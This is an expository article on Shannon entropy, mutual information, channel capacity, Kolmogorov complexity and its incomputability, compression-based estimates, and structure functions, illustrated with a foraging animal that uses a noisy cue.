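# Shannon information, Kolmogorov complexity and measures of information for agents

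## Shannon's measure of information and the terms needed for agents (1948)

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information, usually in bits, and determines how far data can be compressed and how reliably it can be sent. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first of its two founding measures in 1948. His measure applies to a random source, such as a stream of telegrams, and depends only on how probable each message is. The second, Kolmogorov complexity, dates from the 1960s and applies to a single object. It is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs that object. Neither measure takes account of anyone who might use the information. Later researchers have tried to account for users that are systems able to observe, act and pursue goals, and most of them build on Shannon's quantities.

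### The communication problem

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the problem of communication as reproducing at one place a message selected at another. A source produces the message, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, a channel carries the signal and may add noise, and a receiver decodes what arrives. The designer does not know in advance which message will be sent, so the system must work for every possible one. Its design therefore depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities. Shannon acknowledged that messages usually have meaning, but he considered meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". For example, a telegraph line needs the same capacity to send news of a death as to send an equally probable string of nonsense.

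The source in this theory is a random process whose probabilities the designer knows. Those probabilities can be highly structured. Shannon estimated that the structure of ordinary English, counted over stretches of up to about eight letters, determines roughly half of what a person writes.

### Entropy and the source coding theorem

A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit of information. Shannon credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and N switches store N bits because they have 2^N possible states. The number of bits is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which is why the measures that follow use logarithms.

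When outcomes differ in probability, the rarer ones are more informative. The surprisal of an outcome x with probability p(x) is log₂ 1/p(x): one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, nothing for a certainty. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal over all outcomes of a random variable X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

Shannon derived this formula from three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. For equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. If a choice consists of two successive choices, its uncertainty should equal that of the first plus that of the second multiplied by the probability that the second is needed. For example, outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.459 bits. Tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and, only on tails, choosing between the last two outcomes at odds of two to one (0.918 bits, half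 of the time) gives the same outcomes and the same total. Only the entropy formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements. Shannon put little weight on this proof. He thought the real justification for entropy lay in its consequences, the clearest of which concerns coding.

Consider a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two binary digits per letter would do. Shannon's code, which is 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, needs only 1.75 on average, exactly the entropy of the source, because each code word is as long as its letter's surprisal. The source coding theorem generalises the example. In the form that Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give it, let L be the smallest average length of any code in which no code word is the beginning of another, so that the receiver always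 knows where a word ends. Then

H(X) ≤ L ≤ H(X) + 1

The possible extra digit arises because code words have whole-number lengths. Encoding long blocks of symbols together spreads that digit over the whole block, so the average number of digits per symbol can get as close to the entropy as desired, though no code can bring it below the entropy.

### A forager and its cue

Suppose an animal looks for food every morning. The food lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and a cue (a scent, say) points to the correct side 90% of the time. Write X for the side with the food and Y for the side the cue indicates. The four combinations have these probabilities:

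| | Cue points left | Cue points right |
|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food on the right | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before the animal perceives the cue its uncertainty about the food is H(X) = 1 bit. If the cue points left, the food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, which leaves

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

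A cue to the right leaves the same amount. Conditional entropy is the average of what remains, over all values of the cue:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y=y) = 0.469 bits

Mutual information is the reduction, the number of bits by which knowing one variable lowers uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is symmetric, so an observer learns as much about the cue from the food's location as about the location from the cue. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

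The forager's cue, which is right nine times in ten, carries only about half a bit. Shannon's example is the same kind of channel with a tenth of the error rate, a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. This line transmits 919 bits a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and the correct deduction for that uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990 bits a second. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line of pure noise, where half the digits are right by chance and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

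The remaining 0.469 bits are the average information needed per morning to correct the cues. Suppose an observer knows where the food was and wants to correct a record of 1,000 mornings' cues, about 100 of which were wrong. The observer has to convey which ones were wrong, and the best code for that takes about 469 bits.

Since mutual information is an average, a single observation can still leave the animal less certain than before. In an example adapted from Grünwald and Vitányi, a lamp is dark on nine mornings in ten. When it is dark, the food is certainly on the left; when it is lit, either side is equally likely. The animal begins 95% sure of the left, an uncertainty of 0.286 bits, and a lit lamp raises this to 1 bit. The lit lamp therefore carries −0.714 bits of information, although the lamp carries 0.186 bits on average. Grünwald and Vitányi count this as a defect of the probabilistic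 definition because it conflicts with the ordinary idea of information. It seems less of a defect for an agent, because 95% confidence would be misplaced on a morning when the lamp is lit.

### Channel capacity

The amount that a channel conveys depends on its input. If the food lay on the left every morning, the same cue would carry nothing, because there would be nothing left to learn. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve:

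C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A channel that flips one binary digit in ten carries the most information, 0.531 bits per digit, when its two inputs are equally likely, so the forager's cue already reaches the channel's capacity.

This number matters because of Shannon's best-known theorem. Some code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so above it. The result surprised people because the obvious remedy for noise is repetition, which slows transmission. MacKay calculates the effect of repetition on the 10% channel in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3% and the speed to a third. Reaching the error rate of one in 10¹⁵ that a usable disk drive needs takes about 60 repetitions. Shannon proved that better codes can reach any such target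 at any fixed rate below 0.531.

They do it with long blocks and a sender who encodes for the receiver's benefit. The forager gets only one cue for each choice, and nobody has arranged the cues into a code, so it will still choose wrongly one morning in ten despite the theorem. For the animal, 0.531 bits measures how closely the cue and the food are associated.

### The data processing inequality

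No one can add information about the food by working on the cue. For any function T,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y))

and the same holds if the processing involves chance. This is the data processing inequality. Suppose the forager has three cues, each right 90% of the time, whose errors are independent of one another. Together they carry 0.862 bits about the food, less than three times 0.531 because they partly repeat each other. If the animal keeps only the majority verdict, it holds a signal that is right 97.2% of the time and carries 0.816 bits. The missing bits recorded whether the cues were unanimous. They would never have changed the animal's choice of side.

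Reversible processing loses no information. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by applying the data processing inequality twice, once to the step that relabels the values and once to the step that restores them.

### Agents, environments and goals

Shannon's basic diagram runs from sender to receiver. An agent also acts, and its actions can affect what it observes next, so the diagram has to become a loop. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that assumes very little. The agent emits actions and the environment emits observations, each drawn from its own finite set of at least two symbols. They take turns, and the sequence so far is the history. An environment is any rule that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next observation, and an agent is any rule that does the same for the next action.

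Most writers on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, call the second rule the agent's policy and use "agent" for the system that follows it. The definition does not involve reward, a body or a mind. It is also symmetric. Abel and colleagues point out that swapping the two sets of symbols turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

For the forager, the actions are "go left" and "go right". Each observation has two parts: whether yesterday's search found food and where today's cue points. Four deterministic policies use only today's cue. Following the cue finds food on 90% of mornings, always going left on 50%, always going right on 50%, and going against the cue on 10%. Other policies use more of the history. For example, an animal might follow the cue until the cue has been wrong on most of the last ten mornings, then go against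 it. This would help if the environment sometimes reversed the cue.

Calling one of these policies better than another requires a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent is described as trying to maximise. If food has a utility of 1 and no food has a utility of 0, following the cue has an expected utility of 0.9. Harré (2021), in *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics*, explains that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, an observer can represent them with a utility function and say that the agent behaves as though it maximised that function. This does not imply that the agent contains or consults such a function. Harré quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who calls the belief that an agent picks one option over another because its utility is higher the "Causal Utility Fallacy". In the theory Binmore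 defends, the observer assigns the higher utility because the agent picks that option. Different goals can fit the same choices, so an animal that always follows the cue can be described equally well as wanting food or as wanting to go where the cue points.

### What the measure leaves open

Entropy is defined for a source, but a single object may have no known source. If a coin toss decides which of two novels to send, the message carries one bit, however long the novels are. Grünwald and Vitányi consider all binary strings of length 9,999,999,999,999,999. If every string is equally likely, a code needs that many bits on average, but the string of all 1s can be described in about 55 bits, which give its length in binary and the digit to repeat. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in an individual object without reference to a source.

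Bits also don't measure usefulness. Replace the forager's cue with one that also carries 0.531 bits, but reveals the correct side with certainty on 53.1% of mornings and is absent on the rest. An animal that guesses when the cue is absent now finds food on about 77% of mornings instead of 90%, so the old cue looks better. But suppose the animal can stay at home, and a trip to the wrong side loses it the equivalent of five meals. The old cue is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 meals a morning and the new one 0.531. Changing only the utility function has reversed the ranking of the two cues, although they still carry equal information. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in a passage that Harré quotes, made a related complaint about his own field, that the things people choose between are not neutral and interchangeable like the alternatives in information theory. Luce also cited a second-hand report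 that Shannon, in a private conversation in 1961, called applications outside communication suspect. Later measures of the information that a system can use, or needs to survive, are attempts to answer such complaints.

Shannon's measure also does not include the computation needed to use the information. Suppose the cues for 1,000 mornings arrive at once, scrambled by a fixed rule that is reversible in principle but would take centuries to undo. The scrambled record carries the same 531 bits about the food as the plain one, but the animal may do no better with it than by guessing. Shannon came close to this problem when he discussed a machine that prints the digits of π. Its output involves no chance, so its entropy is zero, and no channel is needed because the recipient can build a second machine. He added that this may be impractical, in which case the engineer can treat the digits as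 random and send them over a channel at 3.32 bits per digit.

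## Kolmogorov complexity and how it differs from Shannon's measure (1964–1974)

The machine that prints the digits of π is a short description of those digits. Kolmogorov complexity applies this idea to every object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed it independently, in papers published in 1964, 1965 and 1966.

Kolmogorov helped found modern probability theory, but he doubted that probabilities could measure every kind of information. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), the English translation of his 1965 paper, he accepted Shannon's method for a flow of congratulatory telegrams, which are numerous and follow stable statistical patterns. He saw no such basis for applying it to *War and Peace*, because that would require placing the novel in a set of possible novels and giving each a probability. He raised the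 same difficulty about the hereditary information needed to reproduce a cockroach.

### Programs that mark their own end

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and a tape of squares that hold symbols. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table determines what it writes there, where it moves next and whether it halts. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. Any general-purpose programming language is universal in this sense if the computer's memory is unlimited.

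Most of the results below use self-delimiting programs. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin gives the machine a separate program tape that it can only read from left to right. The tape has no end marker, and a run succeeds only if the machine halts on the program's last digit, so no valid program can be the beginning of another. Shannon's code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have the same property, so the source coding theorem also applies to shortest programs.

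Marking the end takes a few bits. The number one million, for example, has 20 digits in binary. The code puts the length of that numeral (20, or 10100 in binary) in front of it, and then puts five 1s, one for each digit of the length, and a 0 in front of that. The machine counts the 1s up to the 0, reads a length of that many digits, and then reads a number of that length. The total is 31 bits. In general, a number n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.

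Let U be a fixed universal machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of its shortest program:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The conditional complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as free input:

K(x|y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }

If y is the same string as x, the program only has to copy its input, so K(x|x) is a small constant.

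### The choice of machine

These definitions seem to depend on U, because a language with a built-in command for π gives π a shorter program. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov called fundamental, limits the dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Chaitin proved that a suitable U exists by constructing one. His machine counts the 0s at the start of its program until it reaches a 1. If there are i 0s, it simulates machine number i in a fixed list and treats the remaining digits as that machine's program. Any program for machine i therefore works on Chaitin's machine with i + 1 extra digits in front. The number of extra digits depends only on i, so it is the same for every x.

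Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) makes the same argument with programming languages. A compiler written in LISP can translate any Java program, so the shortest LISP program for an object exceeds the shortest Java program by at most the compiler's length. Similarly, a compiler written in Java that translates LISP limits how much longer the shortest Java program can be.

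Constants like this one appear throughout the theory. O(1) stands for a quantity that stays below a fixed bound for all objects, and O(log n) for one that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the object's length n.

### Most strings have no short program

A program can print any string x of n binary digits by containing it in full, so K(x) ≤ n + O(log n), where the logarithmic term is the number of digits needed to state the length. Few strings have programs much shorter than this. Only 2^m − 1 binary programs have fewer than m digits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a complexity below m. Among the 2^n strings of length n, the fraction with K(x) < n − k is therefore less than 2^−k. For example, fewer than one in a million strings of a million digits has a complexity below 999,980.

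A string is incompressible, or Kolmogorov random, if no program much shorter than the string outputs it. This definition makes it meaningful to call an individual string random. Probability theory alone cannot do so, because a fair coin produces every string of a given length with equal probability.

### Four sequences of a million bits

We can compare four sequences, each a million binary digits long. The first is all zeros. The second is the first million binary digits of π. The third comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short "seed" (here 128 bits) into a long sequence that looks random. The fourth records fair coin tosses.

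| Sequence | What an observer assumes about the source, and the resulting entropy | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Always emits 0: 0 bits. Fair coin: 1,000,000 bits | At most 31 bits plus a very short program |
| Digits of π | Computes π: 0 bits. Fair coin: 1,000,000 bits | At most 31 bits plus a program for π |
| Pseudorandom output | Known generator and seed: 0 bits. Known generator, random seed: 128 bits. Fair coin: 1,000,000 bits | At most 159 bits plus the generator's program |
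| Coin tosses | Fair coin: 1,000,000 bits | Almost certainly at least 999,980 bits, and at most slightly more than 1,000,000 |

Entropy differs between rows only when the assumed source differs. If the source is assumed to be a fair coin, each of the four sequences has probability 2^−1,000,000 and therefore a surprisal of a million bits. This includes the million zeros, even though most people who saw them would start to doubt the coin. K(x) is almost a million bits lower for the zeros than for a typical record of tosses, and it requires no assumption about where either came from.

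In Python, a program for the zeros takes 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits per character. A program for the digits of π is longer, perhaps a few hundred characters, but it hardly grows with the number of digits. To print ten million digits instead of one million, it would need only the few extra bits that state the larger number.

The pseudorandom sequence also has a short program, made up of the generator, the seed and the length. The counting argument shows that for most seeds no program is much shorter. If different seeds give different outputs, there are 2^128 possible outputs, and fewer than one in a million has a complexity below 108 bits. K(x) is small here even if nobody knows the seed and an observer with limited computing time cannot tell the sequence from coin tosses. Kolmogorov acknowledged that his definition has an important disadvantage of this kind, because it leaves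 out how hard it is to get from the program to the object. Some very short programs take "a thoroughly unreal duration" to run.

Entropy is more useful than K(x) for planning ahead, as in designing a telegraph line, because K(x) describes an object that already exists and does not determine what the same source will emit next.

### Why the two measures agree on average

For a typical record of coin tosses, the entropy of the source and the complexity of the record are both about a million bits. Similar agreement holds for every source whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Let P be the distribution of such a source, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that calculates P(x) to any required precision. The average complexity of the source's output then lies within about K(P) bits of its entropy:

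0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + O(1)

Grünwald and Vitányi obtain the lower bound from the source coding theorem. Shortest programs form a code in which no code word begins another, and the average length of such a code cannot be less than the entropy. For the upper bound there is a simple argument in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). Write a program that decodes Shannon's code for the source, and put the code word for x after it. The code word is about as long as the surprisal of x, so for every x

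K(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P(x) + K(P) + O(1)

Averaging over x gives the bound. The additive constant depends on the source, because the decoder has to contain a description of P, and a complicated source needs a long one. Shalizi calls the constant unimportant, which is fair for one simple source and many outcomes. Grünwald and Vitányi give the extreme example of a source that always emits the same long, incompressible string. Its entropy is zero, but if the string has a million digits, the average complexity is about a million bits. The theorem still holds, because any description of P contains the string. If the machine receives P as a separate input, the K(P) term disappears and the average of K(x|P) equals the entropy to within a constant.

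The forager's cue is a less extreme example. A record of its errors over 1,000 mornings, with a 1 for each morning the cue was wrong and a 0 for each morning it was right, has an entropy of 469 bits if the errors are independent. P has a short description, consisting of only the error rate, the number of mornings and the rule for multiplying probabilities, so the average complexity of such records is 469 bits plus a small overhead.

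The two measures can, however, differ without limit on a single object. A record with no errors has a surprisal of 152 bits, while its program only has to print 1,000 zeros. Lengthening the record to a million mornings raises the surprisal to 152,000 bits and adds about a dozen bits to the program. By the inequality above, K(x) can exceed the surprisal by at most about K(P), so the gap can grow without limit only when the surprisal is the larger of the two.

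Large gaps are too rare to affect the average. If the universal machine is fed coin tosses in place of a program, it reads any particular program of length l with probability 2^−l. No program is the beginning of another, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most 1. Each string x has its own shortest program, of length K(x), so the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings is also at most 1. (These weights form the universal prior, which later definitions of intelligence use.) If K(x) is more than k bits below the surprisal of x, then P(x) is less than 2^−k times 2^−K(x). The probabilities of all such strings therefore sum to less than 2^−k, so a gap of more than 20 bits occurs less than once in a million times.

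### Information that two objects share

Shannon's mutual information concerns two random variables. Algorithmic mutual information concerns two particular objects, such as a novel and its translation. It is the number of bits by which having one object shortens the shortest program for the other:

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y\*) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) + O(1)

Here y\* is the shortest program for y, and K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings as a pair.

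Kolmogorov gave the example of a table of random decimal digits and a second table that replaces each digit with the last digit of its square, so that 4 becomes 6 and 7 becomes 9. A 0 or 5 in the table of squares has one possible origin, but any other digit has two (a 9 can come from 3 or 7). About eight digits in ten are ambiguous in this way. An original digit carries 3.32 bits, and the ambiguity leaves 0.8 bits unknown on average, so the table of squares provides about 2.52 bits per digit about the original. For tables of 1,000 digits, the original has a complexity of about 3,320 bits and the squares about 2,520. The pair also has a complexity of about 3,320 bits, because the original determines the squares, so the mutual information is about 2,520 bits.

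The original also provides 2,520 bits about the squares, since it determines them completely. This is an instance of the symmetry of information, which rests on the following equation:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x\*) + O(1)

One half of the proof is easy and shows why self-delimiting programs are useful. Appending the shortest program that computes y from x\* to x\* itself gives a program for the pair. The machine can tell where x\* ends, so it computes x, reads the rest and computes y. The complexity of the pair is therefore at most the sum on the right plus a constant. The other half, proving that no shorter program exists, is much harder.

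The equation fails if x replaces x\*. Chaitin showed that the error then has no fixed bound, and Grünwald and Vitányi give the correct allowance as a logarithmic one:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) + O(log n)

The reason is that x\* contains slightly more information than x. Anyone who has x\* can run it to get x and measure its length to get K(x). Anyone who has both x and K(x) can find a shortest program by running all programs of length K(x) until one outputs x. But no algorithm can compute K(x) from x alone. K(x) is not much larger than n, so stating it takes O(log n) bits, or about 30 bits for a string of a million digits.

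Most of Shannon's results about mutual information have counterparts in Kolmogorov's theory. Grünwald and Vitányi show that for a computable joint distribution P, the average of I(x:y) differs from Shannon's mutual information by at most about 2K(P) bits. They also report Leonid Levin's data processing inequality for individual strings, under which applying a function f to x cannot raise the information that x carries about y by more than K(f) plus a constant. If the processing involves chance, the probability of a gain of d bits is at most proportional to 2^−d. One difference is that I(x:y) cannot be negative by more than a constant, whereas in Shannon's theory a single signal can reduce certainty, as the lit lamp did for the forager.

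The two measures also differ on objects that involve no chance. Two people who each hold a copy of the same million coin tosses share a million bits under either measure. Two people who each hold the first million digits of π share no Shannon information if the source can emit nothing else. The algorithmic mutual information between their copies is K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the digits, which is at most a few thousand bits.

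### Why no program can calculate K

The proof that K is incomputable adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" has only thirteen words, yet it seems to name that number.

In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of the word "name", but programs are precise. Suppose some program could calculate K(x) for every x. It could be extended to go through all strings in order of length, calculate the complexity of each, and output the first one whose complexity is at least one million. Such a string exists by the counting argument. If the calculating program and the extra instructions take 10,000 bits, and stating the number one million takes 31, the whole program has 10,031 bits. Its output would therefore have a complexity of at most 10,031 and also of at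 least one million, which is impossible. If the calculating program were longer, a larger target would produce the same contradiction, because the number of bits needed to state the target grows only with its logarithm. So no program can calculate K.

A computer can still approach K(x) from above. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and keeps the shortest one that has output x so far. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but in general nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might output x later.

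*Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) uses Berry's paradox to establish a limit on what formal systems can prove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A computer can therefore list all the theorems by checking every possible proof in order of length. Suppose that the axioms take n bits to state and that the system proves only true statements about complexity. A program containing the axioms could list theorems until it found one of the form "K(s) > m", where m is at least the program's own length, and then output s and halt. If it found such a theorem, it would be a program for s shorter than K(s), which is impossible. The system therefore has no such theorem, so for some constant c that does not depend on the axioms, it cannot prove that any string has a complexity greater than n + c.

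Almost all long strings exceed this limit. If n + c is 10,000, a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of at least 999,980, yet the system cannot prove that its complexity exceeds 10,000. Chaitin concluded that proving that a particular n-bit string is random takes about n bits of axioms.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalled telephoning Gödel in 1974 to describe his own new proof. Gödel had used the liar paradox in his proof, and he answered that it does not matter which paradox one uses.

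Chaitin also worked out how many bits of axioms are enough to determine every complexity up to n. Let h be the number of programs with at most n digits that eventually halt. Given h as an axiom, a computer can run all programs with at most n digits together until h of them have halted. The rest will never halt, so the computer can read off the complexities. The numbers n and h together fit into n + 1 bits. However, the proofs are enormously long unless the axioms practically list the theorems to be proved.

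Chaitin's limit is a poor measure of how powerful a theory is, though some popular accounts treat it as one. Adding an axiom that records a million coin tosses would raise n by about a million without helping anyone prove that a string is complex. The constant c also depends on the choice of universal machine.

### What a compressor can establish

DeDeo points out in *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete* that Kolmogorov's 1965 paper proposes a quantitative measure that nobody can ever calculate. The measure therefore seems useless in practice.

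Compression software gives an upper bound on K(x), because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program for the original file x. If a compressor reduces a file of a million bits to 300,000, then K(x) is at most 300,000 plus a constant for the decompressor. A better compressor can only lower this bound.

A compressor never provides a lower bound on a file's Kolmogorov complexity. If it fails to shrink the file, the file may be random or may have a structure that the compressor isn't designed to detect. A program that searches for repeated patterns will find little to use in the digits of π or the pseudorandom sequence, so its output for each will be about a million bits long.

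Grünwald and Vitányi nevertheless argue that for many compressors the compressed length is close to K(x) for most strings "of interest". Shalizi's notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* states that no algorithm approximates K, including the common compressor gzip. These claims are compatible because a compressor can do well on typical output from a source that suits it, even though no algorithm can guarantee a small error for all strings. Treating a compressed length as a good estimate of K therefore requires an assumption about where the data came from, as Shannon's measure does.

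Mutual information is harder to estimate with a compressor than complexity is. I(x:y) is calculated by adding K(x) and K(y) and subtracting K(x,y). A compressor overestimates all three terms by unknown amounts, so its estimate of I(x:y) can be too high or too low.

Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi have used such estimates anyway, to group files by similarity. If C(x) is the compressed length of x, and xy is the file that results from joining x and y, their normalised compression distance is

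NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is near 0 if the compressor can use one file to shorten the other, and near 1 if the files have nothing in common. Ferbus-Zanda (2010), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, reports that the method sorted Russian literary texts by author and produced a family tree of 52 European languages that agrees with the linguists' tree. She calls the replacement of K by a program such as gzip "quite a daring step". She also questions the assumption that compressing xy removes from y whatever x already contains, and has no full explanation of why it works. These results are good evidence that compressors can detect resemblances among files of one kind, but much weaker evidence that the compressed lengths are close to K, because a method can rank distances correctly while overestimating every complexity.

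### How much the constant matters

The invariance theorem shows that a string's complexity on two universal machines differs by at most a constant, but it does not limit the size of that constant. For any string s of a million coin tosses and any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that outputs s when its program is the single digit 0. If the program begins with 1, V passes the remaining digits to U, so V is also universal. On V, the complexity of s is one bit, and that of every other string is at most one bit higher than on U. The constant that separates U from V is about a million bits.

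V is obviously contrived. Kolmogorov expected that "reasonable" machines would give results that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He did not prove this or define "reasonable", and he doubted that anyone could single out one machine without an arbitrary choice. His estimate is still useful for judging when the constant matters.

Suppose that the complexities measured on any two reasonable machines differ by at most 500 bits. This is negligible for a long novel. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, which gave an upper bound of 0.9 to 1.4 bits of information per character for a reader who already knows the language and style. For a novel of three million characters, that range spans 1.5 million bits, 3,000 times the assumed difference between machines. But the forager's record of 1,000 mornings has only 469 bits, fewer than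 the 500 by which the machines may differ. Kolmogorov considered it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 carries about 1100. In Python, the obvious program for printing either sequence takes 104 bits, 100 of which have nothing to do with the four digits.

Changing the machine can shift each string's complexity by up to c bits, so two strings keep their order if their complexities differ by more than 2c bits. Of the four sequences, the coin tosses are the most complex on any reasonable machine, because they exceed the others by hundreds of thousands of bits. The order of π and the pseudorandom sequence may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for π. Rules of behaviour such as "follow the cue" and "always go left" are so short that a change of language can easily reverse their order.

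Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and think it is not very meaningful to say that a particular string has a complexity of exactly b bits. They prefer statements about how K grows as strings get longer. For example, the first n digits of π have a complexity of O(log n), while the complexity of n tosses of a biased coin grows in proportion to n.

Shalizi's objection would remain even if everyone could calculate K and agreed on a machine. K is highest for random strings, so *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes it as a good measure of randomness but a poor measure of complexity in the ordinary sense. A million coin tosses have a far higher K than a novel of the same length, although a reader can learn much more from the novel. Sophistication, which counts only the structural part of an object's shortest description, is one attempt to solve this problem.

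## Separating structure from randomness in a single object (1974–2014)

A record of a million coin tosses can have high Kolmogorov complexity, but studying it does not help anyone predict the next toss. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004) call the bits of such a record meaningless information and contrast the record with a series of astronomical observations. A short program for the observations could begin with the laws of gravity, which also apply to other planets and nights, and then give the settings specific to these observations. Kolmogorov and several later researchers tried to divide the shortest description of any object in this way and count only the first part.

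### Two-part codes

A two-part code first states a model and then states the data with the help of that model. The simplest kind of model is a finite set of strings that includes the data. If the set S has |S| members, then log₂ |S| bits are enough to give the position of the string x in a list of them. Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. The two parts together take

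K(S) + log₂ |S|

bits. Since the whole code is a program for x, it can't be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant.

Suppose the forager records whether its cue was right on each of a million mornings, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The record has 900,000 ones and no other pattern. The table compares five models of the record for a receiver who knows its length, and leaves out the short fixed instructions that every model needs.

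| Set of strings used as the model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million digits | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| At least seven-eighths ones | about 5 | 544,000 | 544,000 |
| Exactly 900,000 ones | 20 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
| Exactly 900,000 ones, and the same first 100,000 digits as the record | 46,900 | 422,100 | 469,000 |
| The record alone | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

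Stating the number of ones takes 20 bits because there are about a million possible counts. Replacing the exact count with "at least seven-eighths" saves about 15 bits in the model but adds 75,000 bits to the second part. Copying the first 100,000 digits into the model leaves the total almost unchanged, because each bit added to the model removes one from the second part. A model that includes those digits is overfitted, because they are noise.

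Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle makes this trade-off a practical method of statistics. In the form that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it, the statistician starts with a collection of candidate models and chooses the model H that minimises

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H and the other term is the surprisal of the data under H. For example, ten tosses with six heads take 10 bits if the model is a fair coin. Stating the number of heads first takes 3.5 bits, and picking one of the 210 possible arrangements takes 7.7, which makes 11.2. The principle therefore keeps the fair coin. For the forager's record, it spends 20 bits on the count and saves 531,000.

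The second part has to be the full surprisal of the data under the model, even when the data have a shorter description. Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain why with a string of a million zeros. "Print a million zeros" is a short program whatever the model is, so if the second part could be any program that prints the data, a fair coin would be as good a model as a source that emits only zeros. The string's surprisal is a million bits under the fair coin and zero under the source of zeros.

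### The structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed comparing the best models at every level of complexity. His structure function gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and that a program of at most α bits can list:

h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : S contains x, K(S) ≤ α }

For the forager's record, the function starts at a million and falls to 469,000 by the time α reaches about 20. After that it falls by only one bit for each bit added to α. The set of strings with exactly 900,000 ones is the record's minimal sufficient statistic, meaning the simplest set whose two-part code is as short as K(x), apart from a small allowance. The term comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called a summary of a sample sufficient if it contains all the relevant information.

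A good model should also make the data look typical. The randomness deficiency of x in S is log₂ |S| − K(x|S), the number of bits by which x is easier to describe than most members of S. A string of a million zeros has a deficiency of almost a million in the set of all strings of that length, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a deficiency near zero. Typicality is not enough, because a model can make the data typical and still be needlessly long. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, start from the set of all strings and remove one random string. The record of tosses is still typical of what remains, but the model is now a million bits longer because it must specify the missing string.

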